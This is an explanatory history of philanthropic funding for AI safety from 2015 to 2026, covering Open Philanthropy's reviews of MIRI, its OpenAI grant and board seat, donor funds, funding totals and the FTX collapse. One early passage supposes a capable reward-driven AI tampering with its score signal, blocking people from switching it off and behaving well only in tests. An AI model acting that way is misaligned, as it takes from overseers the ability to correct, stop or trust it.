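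Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift made Karnofsky wonder whether the cause still needed Open Philanthropy, since the events that had persuaded him might also have persuaded other donors. But the field was still small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk's gift, which paid for most of a three-year programme, averaged about $3.3 million a year.

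Open Philanthropy looked closely at the institute's plans and, according to Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 to the same programme. Daniel Dewey, who was helping to run it, then surveyed the whole field for Open Philanthropy. By that September, when GiveWell published its *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), the staff had moved AI higher on their list and were considering a full-time hire. They hired Dewey for the job after a trial period.

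### The decision of 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant an AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An AI that could only do scientific research might qualify, even if it could not do everything people can.

The decision itself came in a second post. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, or by 2036, at 10% or more. He was only moderately sure of this estimate, but he was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He then assessed the cause by the three usual tests:

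- **Importance:** extremely high. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but criminals or dictators might misuse it, or a capable system might pursue the wrong goal and cause a global disaster by accident. He did not think such an accident was very likely. Still, he considered the stakes so much higher than in American policy, where Open Philanthropy also worked, that AI would come out ahead even with a 10% chance of mattering within twenty years.
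- **Neglectedness:** high. A few organisations worked on the dangers, most of them linked to effective altruism, and they had little contact with mainstream researchers. Musk was now concentrating his efforts on OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, and giving it significant funding. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale.
- **Tractability:** reasonable. This had long been his biggest doubt, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and might look nothing like current systems. He now thought there was useful work to do, partly because researchers had shown him specific technical problems.

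One of these problems concerns AI systems that learn by trying to earn a reward. DeepMind, an AI company, had built a program that learned to play Atari games by trying to raise its score. A much more capable system acting in the real world might learn to tamper with the signal that reports its score, and to stop people from switching it off or repairing it. It might behave perfectly in tests because it had not yet learned to do these things. Researchers could start looking for ways to prevent them without knowing when transformative AI would arrive.

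Karnofsky described the decision as a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was making on any other cause that year, mainly in senior staff time. He saw few projects ready for funding. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. For AI, it planned for Dewey to work on the cause full time and for Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead to give it much of their time.

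He also thought a donor could easily do harm. Publicity about the dangers might lead journalists to exaggerate them and governments to regulate too early, which might make AI researchers hostile to the subject. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to consult researchers widely before making large grants.

### Arguments, experts, progress or friends?

Karnofsky had accepted the basic logic years before, and he found little in *Superintelligence* that MIRI had not already said, so his own account doesn't really suggest that better arguments changed his mind. They mattered more for tractability, because he had believed early technical work would be useless and reconsidered only when researchers described problems they could already study.

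Progress in AI made more difference. Karnofsky learned about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari program. Both weakened his 2012 critique, because it is very hard to understand how a deep network reaches its answers, and reinforcement learning might make an agent easier to build than a tool. On both points he had moved towards Yudkowsky's position.

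He also said that during 2015 he significantly changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive. But in 2011 he had told Jaan Tallinn that a similar estimate didn't sound unreasonable. This suggests that part of the change was in how much a 10% chance mattered to him, though the two men were not forecasting quite the same thing, and he could find a number reasonable without acting on it.

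Karnofsky himself gave the most weight to the reaction of academics and other researchers. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the philanthropy press, also credits the Future of Life Institute with helping to win him over. This explanation fits the timing, since AI became a priority within about two months of the Puerto Rico conference. It also fits his earlier reasoning, because in 2011 and 2012 he had counted the lack of impressive endorsements heavily against the Singularity Institute. He was therefore bound to take notice when Russell and others began to show concern.

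But their reaction led him to the strange conclusion that no academic field had real expertise on the dangers of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. If so, neither the researchers' silence before 2014 nor their friendliness afterwards was much evidence either way. He could fairly conclude that his old reason for dismissing the danger had failed, but he still needed a positive reason to think it was real, and for that he had to rely on the arguments and his own judgement.

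Karnofsky's conversations with researchers in early 2016 have the same limitation. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the announcement, about three-quarters of them with established academics or senior researchers at companies. The staff looked for strong sceptics and found fewer than they expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who agreed had not thought much about the subject. The staff were already making plans by then, and Karnofsky said the conversations made them only slightly more positive.

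The influence of friends is the hardest explanation to test. By September 2016 Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute and had argued in his thesis that the far future matters most. Karnofsky said his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He pointed out that his other housemates were not closely involved in the movement and that he saw little of its other members outside work. Some evidence supports him, since he had known and liked people such as Vassar and Shulman for years without adopting their views on AI.

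Still, much of what Karnofsky knew about the opinions of AI researchers came from friends who worked with them. Dewey, who surveyed the field for him, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI. These people may have been right, and they probably knew more about the subject than almost anyone else Karnofsky could have asked. But they could have given him the same reassurance if they were all making the same mistake. In the announcement, he listed the risk of being in an "echo chamber" among his reservations and said it still concerned him, though he did not think it fatal.

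Karnofsky's job had also changed. In 2007 he was advising people who had modest sums to give and wanted evidence that their money would help. By 2014 he was advising a foundation that could withstand many failed projects, and he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he needed to know about many kinds of giving. A donor who can also pay for bed nets can much more easily accept a 10% chance that a cause will matter within twenty years. Karnofsky's account does not explain how Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money he was proposing to spend, came to agree.

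## How did funders decide which AI organisations deserved money?

Once Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority, its staff had to choose which organisations to fund. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that an organisation prevented, so they could judge organisations only by their papers, people and plans.

Karnofsky gave his general answer in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on "hits-based giving". He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Their expected value is the same, but he suspected that much of the best philanthropy looked like the second. The Rockefeller Foundation took such a risk when it funded the crop research behind the "Green Revolution", which may have saved over a billion people from starvation. At a 2017 Open Philanthropy event in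 New York, Karnofsky imagined ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and the tenth succeeds by enough to make up for them.

This approach meant giving up several of GiveWell's rules. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, because by the time an idea has strong evidence, other people have usually funded it. Its staff would not defer to experts, expect to justify every grant fully in writing, or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. If Karnofsky had barred his friends from advising him or asking for grants, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. In place of these rules, he relied on staff who knew a field deeply and had looked hard for counterarguments. He wrote that outsiders would often think such grants overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they would be right.

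In 2011 Karnofsky had warned that donors who always choose the highest estimate tend to choose the charity with the worst evidence. Hits-based giving has the same weakness, since anyone can imagine a best case for a bad project. Karnofsky relied on the judgement of well-informed people to guard against this. That judgement is hard to test, because even if each bet has a one in ten chance of success, a funder who makes ten bets has about a 35% chance of seeing them all fail. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Wildeford proposed a study to measure the success rate and offered $1,500 towards it. In AI safety, such a study would also need some way to recognise a success.

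Open Philanthropy's first AI grant was fairly easy to decide, much easier than judging MIRI. When the Future of Life Institute invited research proposals in 2015, Howie Lempel read the first-round applications for Open Philanthropy with help from Dario Amodei. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the $6 million available would not have covered all the promising proposals, so the staff could see what more money would fund.

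### Twelve reviewers and $500,000

MIRI had concentrated since 2013 on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. Its leaders believed that developers without such a theory would make dangerous mistakes in designing a powerful AI. Few people outside MIRI knew enough about this work to assess it. Nick Beckstead led the investigation for Open Philanthropy in 2016, in these steps:

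1. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months. Beckstead's team asked for work by newer staff, because a large grant would pay for more people like them.
2. Four technical advisers reviewed the first four results: Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. So did eight outsiders, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it.
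3. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.
4. The staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions. Beckstead also asked MIRI about its management and budget.
5. The staff considered every sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The highest figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

The reviewers' favourite paper was about software that checks its own replacements. In this setup, a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must later check its own successor, so the program must rely on proofs made by a system much like itself. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to make this impossible. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar avoided this problem with a series of extra assumptions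 about very large infinite sets. A program that starts with ten of these assumptions can approve a successor that uses nine, which can approve one that uses eight.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One of the technical advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected future AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped.

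The reviewers thought less of "Inductive Coherence", a paper about a gap in probability theory. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, so a sensible person would give it about a one in ten chance of being 7. But standard theory makes the chance either 0 or 1, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi. The paper presented an algorithm whose probabilities for such claims become consistent in the long run.

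One outside reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time was "double-exponential". A program that needs 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, for example, takes about four billion steps when n is 5 and a 309-digit number of steps when n is 10. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could tell, at any point, how close the algorithm was to its final answer. A technical adviser raised a safety problem. An AI could satisfy the paper's definition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it eventually corrected the mistake, but a real AI would have to act before then.

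In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms. He said that he was not looking for practical algorithms, and that he counted a very slow one as progress because no computer could run the existing models of ideal reasoning even in principle. He agreed that real AI systems would use rules of thumb, but argued that these probably wouldn't work well if they approximated something unsound. He guessed that his main disagreement with the advisers was over how hard it would be to make a very intelligent AI safe without understanding how it reasons.

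Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a good outside review, a 60% chance of "meh" and a 20% chance of a bad one. He gave the self-checking paper only a 10% chance of a good one, but it did best. Yudkowsky had warned that whatever ideas eventually made AI safe would probably be simple, so reviewers would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

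MIRI expected the reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their lukewarm response was weak evidence that it had made none. But this defence left MIRI with little that could convince outside donors, who would have to trust researchers whose work other experts did not admire.

The staff and advisers compared everything they had reviewed with what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also tentatively concluded that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research they might fund. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

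They recommended $500,000 anyway, partly because their own assessment might be wrong and few other funders would support such unusual work. MIRI had also written in depth about the problem of giving an AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI's staff had also earned part of the money by spending so much time on the review. Several of these are reasons to reward past work, which GiveWell leaves out when it asks what the next dollar will do. On the other side, the funder's staff worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

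The investigation did little to determine the size of the grant. The staff thought they could argue for any figure in their range, and they chose the one that best signalled their view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. They expected to give similar amounts to good academics in the field, though not to the very best. The grant was the largest MIRI had received to date and its second-largest contribution of any kind (MIRI, 2016).

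The following year, Dewey estimated that agent foundations had about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build safe AI if researchers completed it and did little else on the problem. He lowered this to 10% because other research might succeed without it, and he was most hopeful about training AI systems on human examples and feedback. He still wanted somebody to continue the work, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it.

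### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy's staff had planned to reassess MIRI thoroughly after two years, but in October 2017 they recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year would cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) attributes the change mainly to a very positive review of "logical induction", the result that had been confidential in 2016. Soares had described it as growing out of two weaker papers. One gave probabilities that respected logical relations between mathematical claims, and the other gave probabilities that reflected patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi. The obvious methods for each did not work together, but the new result combined the two.

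The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its staff were still sceptical after weighing their advisers' opinions, but they now thought there was a much better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement.

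By the logic of hits-based giving, one enthusiast can reasonably outweigh several lukewarm colleagues, because an idea whose value everyone can see probably has other funders. But a funder who consults enough experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. If each expert had a 10% chance of being impressed by worthless work, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of thirteen would be impressed. The reviewer's reputation makes it less likely that this happened here, but does not rule it out.

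### $30 million and a seat on the board

In March 2017, between its two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant was sixty times as large as the first one to MIRI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

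Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money. They thought AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within twenty years. In that case, an organisation building the most advanced systems would probably have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit that description. They also distrusted plans for more than ten years ahead, so they preferred to be in a position to respond to events rather than bet on a particular line of research.

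The forecast that OpenAI would be influential was right, and it became one of the most important AI companies in the world. But that doesn't show that funding OpenAI made it safer.

The announcement ended by disclosing personal ties. Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Under rules Karnofsky had described a year earlier, he and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing its staff's personal relationships with organisations it worked with, so readers could not check later grants for such ties in the same way.

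The staff had also examined OpenAI less formally than MIRI. They visited its office and talked to its leaders, other organisations and their own technical advisers, but published no outside reviews. Experts were less likely to doubt OpenAI's ability, since it was doing conventional research at a high level. It was harder to judge what Karnofsky could achieve on its board, and people with no ties to either side would have helped with that.

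The announcement soon drew criticism. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be benefiting instead from the public support of a funder known for its concern about safety. By the author's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's staff had written that OpenAI had significant other sources of money and that they were comfortable with the share Open Philanthropy would provide. But they had set the size of the first MIRI grant partly by the signal it would send, which gave them little basis for objecting if readers treated the $30 million as a signal too.

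Critics later raised the more serious objection that the money had helped speed up a race to build dangerous AI. One compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Thirty draws would give a laboratory with no other money about a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If the laboratory could already afford 200 draws, thirty more would raise its chance only from 87% to 90%. The harm in this model depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere.

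Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later looked through messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky. He thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got started without the grant. Most likely, he thought, it would have gone back to investors and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner than 2019, or its other backers would have given more. He hoped the partnership had slowed things down a little and doubted that it had sped them up. Moskovitz was judging his own decision, but his account is plausible because OpenAI had other rich backers.

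If he is right, the money bought little extra speed, and the value of the grant depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky did with his board seat. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He added that a single director's influence is hard to show and that legal restrictions might limit what anyone could reveal. A forum user recalled hearing from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that the seat had led to good changes that she was not free to describe. Because this account is second-hand and gives no details, outsiders cannot tell whether the partnership made a concrete difference, which was the first question Open Philanthropy had set itself for the follow-up.

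Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. By then a majority of the board could not remove the chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors, so it is doubtful that a single seat in 2017 could have given a funder much lasting control.

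### How smaller donors chose

Someone with $5,000 to give could not commission reviews from professors or ask for a board seat. From 2016, many such donors relied on a forum writer known as Larks, who spent part of each year reading what the AI safety organisations had published. Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget, much as a securities analyst assesses companies, and checked its reserves to see how urgently it needed money. A reader commented on the first review, *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, that this was "exactly the problem I've been debating recently".

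Larks relied heavily on personal judgement to compare the organisations, and admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". In one review, Larks called MIRI's work "a long-shot bet" on its own view of the problem but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was correct. In several years Larks printed the final choice in a simple code so that readers would think for themselves before seeing it.

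Larks could assess only what the organisations made public. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private, for fear that it would help people build dangerous AI. In 2021 Oxford University was preventing the Future of Humanity Institute from raising funds, and the institute could not share its financial information. In that year's review, the last in the series, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered, because some conflicts were confidential. A later survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, did not mainly aim to direct donations and suggested that readers give through specialist funds.

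The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism opened in 2017, pools donors' money. A small group of fund managers decides which applications to support, often with modest sums for individuals. In 2019 the managers recommended a $28,000 grant to give mathematics olympiad winners copies of Yudkowsky's novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. One manager published a long explanation, but many readers were unconvinced. The fund could support people whom a large foundation would overlook, but donors had to trust the managers' judgement.

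The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, tries to preserve differences of opinion instead of settling them by compromise. It asks several recommenders to estimate the value of giving each applicant successive sums of money. For example, a recommender might score the first $100,000 for one institute at 10, the second at 6 and the third at 2, and score the same sums for another applicant at 7, 3 and 1. If she has $300,000 to allocate, a computer program simulates her grants by giving the first $100,000 to the institute (10), the next to the other applicant (7) and the last to the institute again (6). The recommenders take turns in the simulation, so each one's money takes account of what the others have already given. They can discuss the applicants and revise their scores, and Tallinn or another funder decides how much money each recommender can allocate.

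An applicant can therefore receive money because one recommender admires it, even if the others think it worthless, whereas a committee that needed a majority would turn it down. Karnofsky had similarly wanted few people to make each decision, because he thought compromises rarely produce hits. The program adds consistency by making recommenders state how quickly an organisation would run out of good uses for money, but it cannot make their scores more accurate.

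### MIRI's change of course

In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, Soares had also used the dispute with Open Philanthropy's reviewers to explain publicly how MIRI's approach differed from others. But MIRI's leaders gradually lost confidence in their research. In 2017 they started a new programme that involved more engineering. Open Philanthropy increased its support again in 2020, recommending about $7.7 million over two years. That December, MIRI announced that the new programme had largely failed and that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort.

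At the start of 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to stop the development of more powerful AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which became a bestseller, argued that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That winter MIRI held its first public fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was to match the first $1.6 million.

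The 2016 reviewers judged the research accurately. Developers built today's most capable systems with deep learning, and agent foundations has contributed very little to making them safe. Companies rely heavily on training from human feedback, the approach Dewey preferred. MIRI's staff believe this method will fail once an AI is much more capable than the people supervising it, and its success so far does not prove them wrong. But even if they are right, that would not show that the mathematics Open Philanthropy paid for was useful.

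It is harder to say whether the grants were a mistake. Dewey had given the research about a 10% chance of being useful, so its failure could not have been a surprise. The staff had also hoped that MIRI would do good in unpredictable ways, as it had before by drawing other researchers into the field. A bestselling book might qualify, although the staff had named MIRI's way of communicating as one of its main risks. In 2012 Karnofsky had criticised the institute for spending its time on things like popular books instead of research. MIRI's donors now pay mostly for that kind of work. Those donors can at least see how many people read the book, but governments have not agreed to the halt it calls for.

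## How much has been given, by whom, and what happened when FTX failed?

Nobody keeps an official count of what donors give to AI safety. The usual starting point is a forum post, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which collects earlier estimates and adds up the main funds' published grants. It covers research on extinction and similar dangers from advanced AI, but not work on fairness, privacy or jobs. For the latest years, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives that funder's own commitments, and *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough figures for eleven funders. The totals for 2015, 2023, 2025 and 2026 are sums of separate figures.

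| Year | Amount | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $5 million | GiveWell | Budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, plus a year's share of Elon Musk's gift |
| 2017 | about $9 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | All AI safety spending |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist money, from Open Philanthropy's list of grants |
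| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord | Spending to reduce the risk from AI |
| 2023 | about $80 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $111 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated | The funders in its author's table |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments only |
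| 2025 | about $550 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Eight funders, with some overlap |
| 2026 (expected) | about $1.8 billion | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Nine funders, with some overlap |

Part of the growth comes from changes in what people counted. The $9 million for 2017 can't include Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, because one year's share of that grant would have been $10 million. For 2024, Coefficient's figure for its own giving is larger than the forum author's total for the whole field. Coefficient includes security and "fieldbuilding" (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the work). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants that year at only $46 million.

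Multi-year grants cause another difference. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of that sum. A total based on commitments would include the whole $68 million in 2026, while one based on payments would spread it over three years.

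Coefficient's commitments still grew, by its own figures, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Its staff expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone they committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### The main funders

In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy accounted for 57% of the three funders' total. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also estimates that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, and that universities and individual donors added around $13 million. With these included, Open Philanthropy's share falls to a little over a third.

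By 2025 the field depended more heavily on Coefficient. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient, nearly three-quarters of the total for all the funders. The $400 million is an estimate from public grants, and Coefficient also makes grants that it doesn't publish.

Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all its causes in 2025, or roughly a fifth. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that such donors have helped start funds for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth. Their share of the AI grants was therefore probably less than a fifth.

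Jaan Tallinn has given steadily, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts its 2025 grants at about $34 million for 89 organisations, with 86% going to AI. The AI portion is close to what the fund spent on AI safety in 2023. The fund provided more than a third of the money from the three main funds that year, but only about 6% of the much larger total in 2025.

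The largest single gift, which is not in the table, came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million worth of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and whose makers had sent him a huge quantity unasked. The gift was nearly twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety from 2017 to about 2024. The institute, which had started its research programme in 2015 with $10 million from Musk, now had an endowment. Because an endowment pays for work over many years, counting the whole gift as 2021 spending would greatly overstate that year's funding. Buterin also gave MIRI $4 million in 2021, and an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave it $15.6 million.

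Small donors have given much less. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in August 2026. In 2022, about half of the fund's money came directly from donors and around 40% came from Open Philanthropy. The fund was important because it made smaller grants, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Members of Giving What We Can gave roughly $1 million a year to AI safety.

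In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced it was closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces its successor, which starts with about $1 million and a full-time team. The new managers expect most grants to be below $150,000, and they argue that the field is now limited more by a shortage of organisations able to use large sums than by a shortage of money.

Several other funders may reduce Coefficient's share. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025, and its growth in the first half of 2026 suggested about $350 million for that year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, might give $250 million for AI safety and related work. Both forecasts are guesses from partial information. If every forecast in *AI safety funder bulletin* proved right, Coefficient would provide about 56% of the money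 in 2026.

### Has Coefficient given $4 billion or $8 billion?

Reports of Coefficient's total giving differ by a factor of two. When it changed its name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014, and an Associated Press interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* used the same figure. A year later, an Associated Press report on the website of KSL, a Utah broadcaster, put the total at more than $8 billion, as did Coefficient's page for journalists.

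Both figures can be right, because they are rounded down and giving was very rapid in the year between them. Coefficient's home page put the total at over $5 billion in June 2026. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) put it at $7 billion by early September. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that it had so far spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in the previous year. Part of the rise came from global health. In July Coefficient increased its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell announced the increase to its donors in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

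AI safety's share of the total has grown. By the forum author's count, AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy gave from 2017 to about 2024. Coefficient directed over $650 million to all causes in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, and by its own figures about a quarter of that, $168 million, went to AI safety. The share was about a third in 2025, and in September 2026 Coefficient expected it to be around half for that year. The forum author's $336 million and Coefficient's later figures add up to about $1.7 billion, or roughly a fifth of the $8 billion. This sum is approximate because the forum author counted fewer kinds of work than Coefficient does. The largest part of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving still went to global health.

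### The Future Fund

In 2022 AI safety briefly seemed likely to gain a second donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire by running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill had encouraged him to earn money to give away, which the movement calls "earning to give". In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-run prospects. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's first investigation of MIRI, ran the fund, and MacAskill was an adviser.

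The fund's staff planned to give at least $100 million in the first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Even the lower figure was more than the three main AI safety funds spent on AI safety in 2023, though the Future Fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million, including around $20 million for AI safety. The forum author estimated that the AI total had reached $32 million by August, about as much in six months as Tallinn's fund spent on AI safety in all of 2023.

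The largest AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine to study alignment theory. The fund also paid $250,000 for a survey asking researchers when AI would exceed human performance. It accepted only about 4% of applications, but it moved quickly and let many outside "regrantors" recommend grants from their own budgets.

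In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw money from FTX, which could not pay them because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on November 10, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

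Some people had already hired staff or left jobs because they expected grants that never arrived. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for support, but it also paused most new commitments to longtermist causes, including AI safety, while its staff reconsidered their standards. FTX's failure also affected charities that had never asked it for money, because good projects were now competing for less funding.

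*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) described effective altruist grants as falling steadily since 2022, although later data changed some of the post's conclusions. Coefficient afterwards reported that its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, so at least that year does not fit the trend.

### Paying the money back

Grantees who had already been paid also had a problem, because the money might belong to FTX's customers. American bankruptcy law allows administrators to recover some payments a failed company made in the ninety days before it filed. They can usually go back two years for payments, such as donations, that an insolvent company made without getting fair value in return. A charity could therefore owe money it had accepted in good faith and already spent on salaries.

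For this reason, the forum author left out grants made after the start of August 2022 and warned that even the $32 million might be too high. Some organisations returned money voluntarily. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, decided to give up $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and the Future Fund in 2022. FTX's administrators also raised money for customers by selling its assets, including a stake in Anthropic.

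FTX's failure was worse for charities than an ordinary loss of support because grants they had already received could be clawed back. A charity that loses a donor can normally spend its reserves while it looks for another, but these reserves were also at risk, so careful managers had to set money aside just when their income had stopped.

### What the movement learned

A law firm hired by Effective Ventures to investigate its links with FTX found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees had known about the fraud. Some effective altruists wanted a wider inquiry, because *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. The warnings concerned his honesty and his management of Alameda, not the later theft of deposits, but they might still have made the leaders slower to present him as a model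 for young donors. Effective Ventures decided to break up, and its projects became independent organisations. Previously, a claim against the parent charity had threatened all of them.

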